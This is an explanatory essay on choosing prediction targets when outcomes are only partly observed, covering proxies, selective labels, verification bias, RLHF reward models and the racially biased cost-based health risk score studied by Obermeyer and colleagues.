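# Choosing what an AI system should predict when the outcome that matters is only partly observed

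## Outcomes, targets and the ways a label can be missing

In supervised machine learning, a program adjusts itself until its predictions match the known answers in thousands of past cases, then makes predictions for new ones. Its designers first have to decide what counts as the answer. A hospital that wants to detect heart attacks could train a model on diagnoses, on the operations patients went on to have, or on deaths within a month, and each choice would produce a different model from the same heart tracings. The choice is hardest when the records capture only part of the outcome the designers care about.

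The outcome of interest, $Y^*$, is what the designers care about, such as illness, harm to readers or the real usefulness of an answer. The target, $Y$, is the variable they train the model to predict, and its recorded value for one case is that case's label. $X$ is the model's inputs, and $S$ is 1 if the case has a label and 0 if it does not. A proxy is a target that stands in for $Y^*$ but differs from it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list some familiar examples in *Ground(less) Truth*: employers care about job performance but train on supervisors' reviews, and lenders care about creditworthiness but train on loan defaults.

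Two gaps can open between what a model learns and what its designers want. One lies between the proxy and the outcome. As Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, in general

$$E(Y^* \mid X) \neq E(Y \mid X),$$

so even a flawless predictor of the proxy will usually be off about the outcome, and more data of the same kind will not help. The other gap comes from missing labels. A flexible model that trains only on labeled cases approaches $P(Y=1 \mid X=x, S=1)$, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) write in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a study of heart disease. The designers need $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ across the deployment population, meaning all the cases on which the system will run, labeled or not.

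### Five conditions of a label

The simplest kind of target is fully observed, which means that every case the system will face has a label and that the label does not depend on anyone choosing to check for the outcome. For example, the emergency-department data that Schubert and colleagues used include deaths within 30 days, both for patients who had an invasive heart test and for those who did not. The records include these deaths whether or not a doctor had suspected a problem.

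Labels can also be missing at random, a term that misleads many people. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain it with blood pressure. Doctors measure it more often in older patients and in those with cardiovascular disease, whose pressures also tend to be higher. In their simulated data, the reading is missing for 80% of young patients without the disease and for 10% of elderly patients with it. If the four combinations of age and disease were equally common, the recorded readings would average about 126 mmHg and the missing ones 117. Within any one group, though, recorded and missing readings look alike, so an analyst who knows each patient's age and disease status can correct for the difference. "Missing completely at random" is the stricter condition, in which the missing cases are a random subset of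 all cases. Facebook (2019), in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, aims for something close to this when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules, by labeling only a sample of what people have viewed.

Labels are missing at random given $X$ when, among cases with the same $X$, whether a case has a label is independent of what the label would be. The two probabilities above are then equal, so training on the labeled cases targets the right quantity. Nobody can confirm this assumption from the dataset alone, because it concerns the missing labels.

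It often fails when labels exist only for cases that an earlier decision picked out. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats these selective labels as a special case of missing data. Doctors examine the coronary arteries by catheterization, threading a thin tube into them, only in patients they have reason to worry about. That worry may come partly from a description of chest pain or a blood test, which a model that reads only the electrocardiogram (ECG) never receives. Two patients with identical ECGs can therefore differ in their chance of disease, and the doctor is more likely to have tested the sicker one.

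Some labels arrive late. Training a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk requires data on who fell ill over ten years, so a patient seen today has no label until a decade has passed. Designers can train the model on patients who received the care of ten years ago, or settle for a target they can measure sooner.

Finally, a label can exist for every case but measure something other than the outcome that matters. Language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Every position in a text except the last has a next token, so no labels are missing, but the labels record what people wrote on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, observe that predicting the next token is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

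### Completeness and validity

Completeness concerns how many cases have a label, and validity concerns whether the label captures $Y^*$. The two vary separately, but people can easily treat completeness as a substitute for validity because they can count missing values but not the cases in which $Y$ differs from an unobserved $Y^*$.

Facebook's figures on hate speech are an example. Of the hate speech Facebook removed when it first published these figures, its automated systems had found 23.6% before any user reported it; by 2021 the share was over 97%. Facebook can compute this rate exactly because it knows how it found each post it removed. But in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Facebook (2021) conceded that the rate does not measure what its systems miss. Even a full log of removals is a poor record of harm, because it omits hate speech that was never removed.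 A hospital has the same problem when it uses health costs to measure patients' needs.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought into machine learning two concepts that social scientists use when measuring things they cannot observe directly. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and construct validity is the degree to which it captures what it is supposed to capture. The harm from a measurement error depends on its pattern. Guerdan and colleagues describe the mildest case as random noise of the same kind everywhere, from which a model can still learn an unbiased estimate of $Y^*$. Errors bias the model if they occur at different rates in positive and negative cases, or if they vary with the features of the case. Errors that vary with features can also affect one group of people more than another.

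To separate validity from accuracy, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, in which you imagine an oracle that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry you about using it. If a model learned to identify rule-breaking posts from past removals, the oracle would flag every post that was removed and miss every rule-breaking post that was left up. Any remaining worries can't come from poor prediction, so they usually come from the choice of target.

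*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that treating a single reasonable proxy as if it were $Y^*$ is brittle, because the evaluation of a model can depend heavily on which proxy its designers picked. When other proxies are available, testing the model against them too gives some protection.

### How decisions get into the labels

Guerdan and colleagues organized these problems with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram includes the inputs $X$, the target $Y$ and the outcome $Y^*$. It also includes the decision $D$ that people make about a case, with or without a model's advice. $Z$ is the information they have that is not among the model's inputs, such as the chest pain a patient describes. $X$ and $Z$ both affect $D$, and $Y^*$ affects $Y$ through measurement. Most of the difficulty comes from the arrows from $D$ to $Y$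 and $Y^*$. For instance, enrolling a patient in a treatment program can raise the patient's medical costs (the proxy) while improving the patient's health (the outcome), which could easily make a model's predictions wrong.

From the diagram the authors derive five sources of what they call target variable bias:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between $Y^*$ and $Y$.
- Intervention effects arise because a decision changes the outcome: a treated patient recovers, and the data never show what would have happened without treatment.
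- Selective labels arise when the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome at all, as when courts can observe re-arrest only among defendants released on bail.
- Selection bias arises when $X$ or $Z$ shaped past decisions, so that some kinds of people are over- or underrepresented among the labeled cases.
- Confounding arises when something in $Z$ influenced both the decision and the outcome. Statistical adjustment for $X$ then cannot fully repair the damage.

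If decisions cannot affect the outcome or its label, there are no arrows from $D$ and the last four biases cannot occur, which leaves only outcome measurement error. Estimating forest cover from satellite images is a task of this kind, because the estimate does not change the size of the forest.

Guerdan and colleagues count human annotation among the tasks that decisions do not affect, because a rater's view of a comment does not depend on what a moderator later does with it. That is true of the rating itself, but decisions may still affect which comments reach a rater. If raters see only the comments that users have reported, the labels are still selective. A fully observed target avoids the problem of selective labels but can still be subject to intervention effects. For example, death within 30 days has a label for treated and untreated patients alike, but treatment affects who dies.

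In medicine the two often occur together. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery outcomes are observed. Researchers have mostly studied simpler cases. In 66 of the 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, researchers assumed that the proxy equals the outcome, that people and the model have the same information, and that decisions do not affect outcomes.

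### Measuring a model: AUC and calibration

Two measures of performance recur in this literature. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(X_i) > f(X_j) \mid Y_i = 1,\ Y_j = 0\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's score, leaving ties aside. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 is a reversed ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Their data hold 434 women with malignant tumors and 460 with benign ones, which makes 199,640 possible pairs, and the AUC of 0.91 means that the model ranks about 91% of those pairs correctly. Only the order counts. Dividing every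 predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, even though a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then seem to have a risk below 1%.

Checking calibration reveals that kind of error. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have or develop the disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in *Calibration*, both tested on two million patients. The models had nearly the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

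Both measures compare predictions with $Y$, and only where a label exists. A good score on either is no evidence about $Y^*$ or about the unlabeled cases. Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on catheterized patients and found AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients. For untested patients they had to use a different outcome, serious cardiac events within 30 days. The AUCs were then between 0.381 and 0.478, which means that patients who went on to have an event tended to get lower scores than those who did not.

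### Learning a target from human comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models learn one from people's judgments. Christiano and colleagues set out the basic loop in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017): a program acts, people compare pairs of short clips of its behavior, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, with a team of 40 contractors to judge its answers. In the standard version, which Lambert (2025) derives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

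$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

Under this formula, scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring answer a 73% probability of being chosen. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make the answers people chose more probable. The language model is then trained on new prompts, with the reward model's score as its reward, and shifts toward answers that score highly. Here $Y^*$ is the real usefulness of an answer and $Y$ is the labeler's pick. The two can differ because a labeler may pick a wrong answer because it sounds confident (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

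### Three fields and one question

In health care, the outcome of interest is usually illness or need, and the labels come from tests, diagnoses, bills and death records. Because doctors order the tests, the most direct measurements exist mainly for patients they were already concerned about.

Content moderation means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules, to protect readers from harm. Users' reports and moderators' removals provide plentiful labels, but only for posts that a person noticed or a program flagged.

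Developers of language models want useful answers, including when the person judging an answer cannot tell whether it is useful. They train on human comparisons of answers and, increasingly, on verifiable rewards, which are scores from a program such as a test suite or proof checker.

Designers in all three fields can often choose a narrower target, one that covers only part of $Y^*$ or a single measurable consequence of it. Practitioners routinely make such swaps. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who replaced a candidate target when it proved, for example, too hard to predict. Such a swap may be merely convenient, but it can also be the sounder choice if the narrower target has a label for everyone and is recoverable, meaning that the model can infer it at least in part from its inputs.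 Designers have to weigh the part of $Y^*$ that a narrower target leaves out against the risk that, with a direct measure and selective labels, the model learns who got tested along with who was ill.

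## A complete record of the wrong quantity: health costs used for health needs

Insurers record what they pay for every patient they cover, so a model that predicts health costs has a label for every patient, including those who were never tested. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score built on these cost records. Health systems across the United States were using the score to decide which patients got extra care, and it understated how ill Black patients were.

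The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets them. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

Ideally, the people running a program would know how much each patient stands to gain from it. Health systems instead assume that the neediest patients gain the most, so they try to predict need rather than the program's effect on each patient. The developer then replaced need with cost. The study tests this second substitution and mostly takes the first for granted.

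### Calibrated for cost, miscalibrated for illness

The data came from insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrollment in the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the program would help.

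Judged against its own target, the score treated the two groups alike. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But when Obermeyer and colleagues counted active chronic conditions, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 and White patients 3.8. With $R$ for the score, $C$ for cost and $H$ for the number of conditions,

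$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}], \qquad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}].$$

Both can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Their care cost $1,801 less per year when the number of chronic conditions was held constant, and $1,144 less when the specific conditions were also held constant. If one group costs less at each level of illness, its members must be sicker, on average, than members of the other group with the same costs. Even perfect predictions of cost would have ranked patients this way.

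Comparing average costs and scores would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) and had a slightly higher average score. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20, and spending on their care had not risen in proportion to their illness.

Lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' dealings with doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients in the sample had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits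 and dialysis, roughly as one would expect if care often came late.

The researchers use the term "label choice bias" for the error that comes from training on a recorded label instead of the unobserved quantity the designers want to predict. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this bias is distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. An auditor who compares predictions with recorded costs for each group will pass this score.

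*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further and argues that the model would also have passed a conventional check of construct validity. That seems too strong. Cost would pass such a check as a measure of how much care people use, but it fails as a measure of need when compared with illness in each group, an ordinary validity test that Obermeyer and colleagues performed.

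### Three targets on the same data

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospitalizations), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They then looked at the patients in the remaining third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

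| Target of the model | Share of all costs in top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues emphasize how similarly the models performed. No column of outcomes varies by more than 4.4 percentage points, while the share of Black patients nearly doubles. The relative differences in performance are not that small, though. The top group of the chronic-conditions model had 41% more of the chronic conditions than the top group of the cost model, and 27% less of the spending. So the choice of target also affected how much illness there was in the top group.

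The middle row shows the result for a narrower target, avoidable costs. These are only part of total costs, but insurers record them just as completely. They are also closer to what care management can change, because these programs work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and they raise spending on primary care and home care. The model trained on avoidable costs selected a sicker group than the model trained on total costs.

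Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could have corrected the score, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrollment at the same rate within each percentile of the score would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Filling the same number of places by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%. That group would have had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the patients who enrolled. These simulations omit some administrative eligibility rules, so a real program would not match them exactly.

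### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

According to the study's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This much larger number comes from a different calculation, not from training on a better target.

The researchers kept the commercial score and its cut-off at the 97th percentile. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it and swapped the two if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. By then, 46.5% of those above the cut-off were Black.

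The swaps use patients' health conditions during the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody knows at enrollment. They also only replace healthier White patients with sicker Black ones. The starting points differ too, because the 17.7% describes the commercial score, while the 14.1% describes the researchers' own cost model on held-out patients. The 46.5% therefore measures how unequal the two groups' health was near the cut-off. The 26.7% is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know what it would gain by changing the target.

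### Recorded illness is a proxy too

Predicting health directly, the usual lesson from the study, still relies on incomplete data. The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis codes, which a doctor has to enter and which can lag behind disease. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that clinicians' judgment and limited resources shape recorded diagnoses, so differences between groups may not reflect differences in disease. If nobody has noticed a patient's diabetes, the count records it as a zero, though a blank would be more accurate. The column therefore looks as complete as the column of costs, even though its values depend partly on which patients were examined.

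The experiment compares two imperfect labels. Cost is completely recorded but is a poor measure of need, while the count of conditions is a better measure but less complete than it looks.

How much this weakens the finding depends on whether Black patients' conditions were recorded less or more completely than White patients'. The barriers that reduce spending on Black patients probably also reduce their chances of a diagnosis. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94. If their conditions went unrecorded more often, the real gap at the cut-off was wider than 4.8 against 3.8, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still select too few Black patients. But their conditions could also have been recorded more completely, since they spent more days in the hospital (0.78 a year against 0.50), which gives doctors more chances to record a condition.

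Laboratory results and vital signs help here because they don't depend on a doctor's decision to enter a diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol. These measurements are imperfect, since someone has to order a blood test and some devices are less accurate for some groups, as pulse oximeters are for people with certain skin characteristics. But the diagnoses and the measurements both show Black patients to be sicker at the same score, so coding habits are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

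Sometimes the patient can supply the label. Slides published by the National Academies contrast the cost score with a model that reads knee X-rays. Doctors grade these X-rays on a standard severity scale, but some groups of patients report more pain than others with the same grade. A model trained to reproduce the grades would miss whatever the scale leaves out. When researchers instead trained a model on patients' own reports of pain, it found signs in the X-rays that accounted for much of the difference in pain between groups.

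### When an extra input makes the model worse

A developer with only cost data can still choose the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that including every available input, as is commonly advised, can be a mistake when the target is a proxy. The advice assumes that a useless input does no harm.

Imagine two patients who each cost $5,000 last year, one living next to a clinic and the other two hours away. Suppose that distance discourages visits but has no effect on illness. The patient who lives farther away was probably sicker, because it took more illness to reach the same cost, and will probably be sicker next year too. But the patient next to the clinic will probably cost more next year, because visits are still easier. A model that predicts cost will therefore use distance to give the nearby patient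 the higher score, which improves its cost predictions but ranks the two patients in the wrong order by illness.

For the general result, let $X$ be the inputs the model already has and $W$ the extra one. The smaller model predicts $\hat Y_X = E[Y \mid X]$ and the larger one $\hat Y_{X,W} = E[Y \mid X, W]$, where $Y$ is the proxy. Then

$$E\big[(\hat Y_{X,W}-Y^*)^2\big]-E\big[(\hat Y_X-Y^*)^2\big] = \Big(E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X,W)]\Big)-2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,W},Y^*\mid X)\big].$$

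The left side is positive when adding $W$ increases the error about $Y^*$. The first term on the right is the amount by which $W$ improves prediction of the proxy, and it is never negative. So $W$ can reduce the error about $Y^*$ only if, among cases with the same $X$, the larger model's predictions tend to rise with $Y^*$ enough to outweigh that term.

The condition is simpler if the larger model is linear in $W$. Among cases with the same $X$, leaving $W$ out gives better predictions of the outcome if $W$ goes up with the proxy and down with the outcome, or the reverse. The same holds if $W$ is unrelated to the outcome, or if it moves in the same direction as both but its covariance with the proxy is more than twice its covariance with the outcome.

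Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with arrests, which stand in for criminal behavior as costs stand in for illness. The extra input is how heavily police patrol a person's neighborhood. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that policing has no effect on behavior, and give the other three links a strength of 0.4, as they do: policing to arrests, behavior to arrests, and past behavior to future behavior. The formulas in their supplement then give these two models:

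- Past arrests only: predicted arrests = 0.224 × past arrests.
- Past arrests and neighborhood: predicted arrests = 0.076 × past arrests + 0.370 × policing.

Adding the neighborhood lowers the mean squared error for future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises it for future behavior from 0.98 to 1.14. Giving everybody the average score would produce an error of 1.00, so the larger model predicts behavior less accurately than the average does.

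None of this applies if the proxy is just the outcome plus independent random noise. Extra inputs then help, or at worst do no harm, which is the assumption behind the usual advice.

The researchers also tried the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted future costs. The larger one used 150 inputs, and the smaller one left out past costs and demographics and used the remaining 128, which described current health. At every program size they examined, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more of those who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more Black patients. Because the researchers removed past costs and demographics together, the test can't separate the two effects. The result suggests that a developer who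 can't replace the cost label may be able to reduce the harm by removing inputs that mostly reflect access to care.

It is hard to know which inputs those are. Developers can compute how an input relates to the proxy, but they usually have to assume how it relates to $Y^*$. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests in one US county. They had no record of who really reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better than the model with it if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to. They recommend collecting the true outcome, where possible, for at least a small group of cases.

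### What developers and regulators did about cost-based scores

Before the study came out, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, without any new fairness technique. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the new target included health and the researchers measured success by chronic conditions.

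On October 25, 2019, the day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum, the maker of the score. They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the departments objected specifically to the algorithm's reliance on past spending.

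The Center for Applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school has helped health systems check their own algorithms since November 2019, and when an algorithm goes wrong, the cause is often label choice bias, according to the UChicago News article *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*. Under the center's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), auditors first define what an ideal algorithm would predict, then look at what the existing one predicts.

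*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels using little data. AEquity needed a sample of only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to identify which of three labels was least biased: total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions. Such a comparison can only choose among labels that a health system already has.

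Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation explicitly extended the ban to "patient care decision support tools." These include tools that assess health status or guide disease management, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. Health organizations had to comply by May 1, 2025, but the American College of Radiology noted that changed priorities and a reorganization at the health department had left the department's enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. The section on decision tools is not among the provisions listed in the official notice (Federal Register, 2026), so it remains in force.

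That section requires organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The text, which the law firm Krieg DeVault reproduces, does not mention what a tool was trained to predict. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied took age and sex as inputs, so a hospital would have to examine it because of those inputs rather than because it predicted costs. A cost-based score without any of the listed inputs would still be subject to the general ban on discrimination, but not to the duty to identify risky tools.

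## Labels that exist only where someone chose to test

A hospital that switches from predicting costs to predicting illness has to take its labels from tests and diagnoses, which exist only for patients someone decided to examine. Courts have a similar difficulty with bail, because a judge wants to know whether a defendant would miss a court date but can observe this only by releasing them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* and pointed out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of the population.

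Missing outcomes prevent only some comparisons between a model and human decision-makers. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve small loans. When the model would have rejected someone the loan officers approved, he could check its prediction against the borrower's repayment record. But he couldn't check the model's prediction when it would have approved someone the officers turned down, because there was no loan to repay.

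Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and the model would approve 500 of those 600 plus 150 of the other 400. If 50 of the 500 defaulted, the default rate among the model's choices could be anywhere from 7.7%, if all 150 would have repaid, to 30.8%, if none would. Collecting more records from the same officers would not narrow that range. Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the problem by testing only decisions stricter than the ones people made. They start with defendants whom lenient judges released, use an algorithm to choose some of them to detain, and compare the results with those of stricter judges.

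Missing outcomes are also a problem for regulators who ask for accuracy figures. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

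### Verification bias

Medical researchers encountered this problem decades earlier. They measure how well a new test detects a disease by comparing it with a reference test, the best available way to establish who is ill. Reference tests can be expensive or invasive, so some patients never have one. O'Sullivan, Banerjee and Heneghan (2018) define verification bias, also known as work-up bias, as the error that arises when only some participants get the reference test or when some get a different one. Begg and Greenes described this bias in 1983 and developed one of the early corrections for it.

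In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. A new test is positive in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors give the reference test to everyone who tests positive, but to only a random tenth of those who test negative. The researchers see 82 confirmed cases, 80 of which the new test caught, so it appears to detect 98% of cases when it actually detects 80%. It also appears to clear only 47% of healthy patients when it actually clears 90%.

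The predictive values are the same whether one counts all 1,000 patients or only those who had the reference test. In both cases, 47% of patients with a positive result have the disease, as do 2.4% of those with a negative result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* states that these values are unbiased if doctors refer patients based on the new test alone, but not if they also use other information about the patient. Suppose the doctors still refer 83 of the 830 patients with negative results, but choose those who look unwell, including 12 of the 20 who have the disease. The disease then seems to affect 14% of people with a negative result, about six times the true share.

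### What a model learns from the tested cases

A predictive value is the chance of disease given a test result. Replace the single result with all of a model's inputs and it becomes $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the quantity the model's designers want. Training on tested patients gives them $P(Y=1 \mid X, S=1)$ instead, and Bayes' rule relates the two:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X, S=1) = P(Y=1 \mid X)\times\frac{P(S=1 \mid X, Y=1)}{P(S=1 \mid X)}.$$

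The fraction compares how often doctors test sick patients with how often they test all patients with the same inputs $X$. It equals 1 if labels are missing at random given $X$. If doctors act on information that isn't in $X$, the fraction is usually above 1, and the model overestimates the risk.

Suppose a group of patients have records that contain identical inputs for the model. One in five has a symptom that doctors notice but do not record. Half of the patients with the symptom have the disease, compared with 5% of the others, so the group's true risk is 14%. If doctors test 90% of the patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it, 36% of the tests come back positive, and a model trained on those results will predict a risk of 36% for the group.

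The factor by which the model overestimates risk varies with $X$, so it can change the ranking, which a constant factor would not do. Suppose a second group has alarming records and a true risk of 30%, and doctors test everyone in it. The model correctly predicts 30% for this group but ranks it below the first group, whose true risk is less than half as high.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes a model trained only on tested cases as predicting whether the outcome is likely in a person whom a human already judged likely to have it, which is narrower than what its designers wanted to predict.

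Unrecorded information of this kind is common. New York City's bail judges can use what they learn in a short hearing, but an algorithm given only criminal records and charges cannot. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) compared a conventional model of pretrial misconduct, trained on released defendants, with one corrected for the missing outcomes. The corrected model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower, even though they had also adjusted its inputs to remove racial disparities.

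Even when doctors or judges have no information that the model lacks, some kinds of cases may never get a label. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants there may have no examples of them in its training data. Statistical corrections for selection usually assume that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases people find easiest to rule out never appear in the labeled data. A model can still score those cases, but only by extrapolating from others.

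They looked for this failure in data from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which gets more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only the reports they accept have data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. In the real data, a model trained on accepted reports gave fairly low scores to the reports that workers confidently screened out, so the researchers saw no sign of the failure. They then built a version of the data with known outcomes by treating every report with a 90% or lower predicted chance of investigation as one that workers had correctly screened out. A model trained on the remaining reports did not generalize to those that workers had confidently screened out, and its results on labeled test cases did not reveal the problem. In a real example, the ECG models of Schubert and colleagues ranked tested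 patients well but untested patients worse than chance.

### Counting untested people as healthy

Many developers of medical models label untested patients negative instead of dropping them. Reading thousands of charts instead would cost too much, and a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of people who get tests. Sometimes the label follows from the definition of the disease. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Several definitions require a laboratory test such as a blood culture, so a patient who never had one counts as negative.

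If tests are accurate, a model trained on these labels learns

$$P(Y=1 \mid X)\times P(S=1 \mid X, Y=1),$$

which is the true risk multiplied by the chance that a sick patient gets a test. The error now runs the other way. In the earlier example, where the true risk was 14% and the tested patients suggested 36%, counting the untested as healthy gives 9.4%.

Chang and Wiens show that dropping untested patients leaves the right target if doctors decide whom to test using only $X$ and test at least some patients of every kind. The model may still have few examples of some kinds of patients to learn from. Counting untested patients as healthy gives the wrong target even then, because the missed cases remain in the data as false negatives.

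Counting untested patients as healthy also treats groups unequally when doctors test them at different rates. Suppose the example includes a second group with the same symptoms and true risk, but doctors test its members half as often (45% of those with the symptom and 5% of those without). The share of tested patients with the disease is still 36%, so a model trained only on tested patients gives both groups the same score. A model that counts untested patients as healthy learns a risk of 9.4% for the first group and 4.7% for the second, if its inputs distinguish the groups.

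Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship." They reserve "undertesting" for a difference between patients at the same level of risk. Doctors might test one group less because fewer of its members are ill, which would be disparate censorship without undertesting. Equal overall rates can also hide undertesting if one group needs more tests than the other. A deployed model can create a feedback loop in which it gives the undertested group low scores, doctors who follow the scores test that group even less, and the next model trains on data that records the untested patients as negative.

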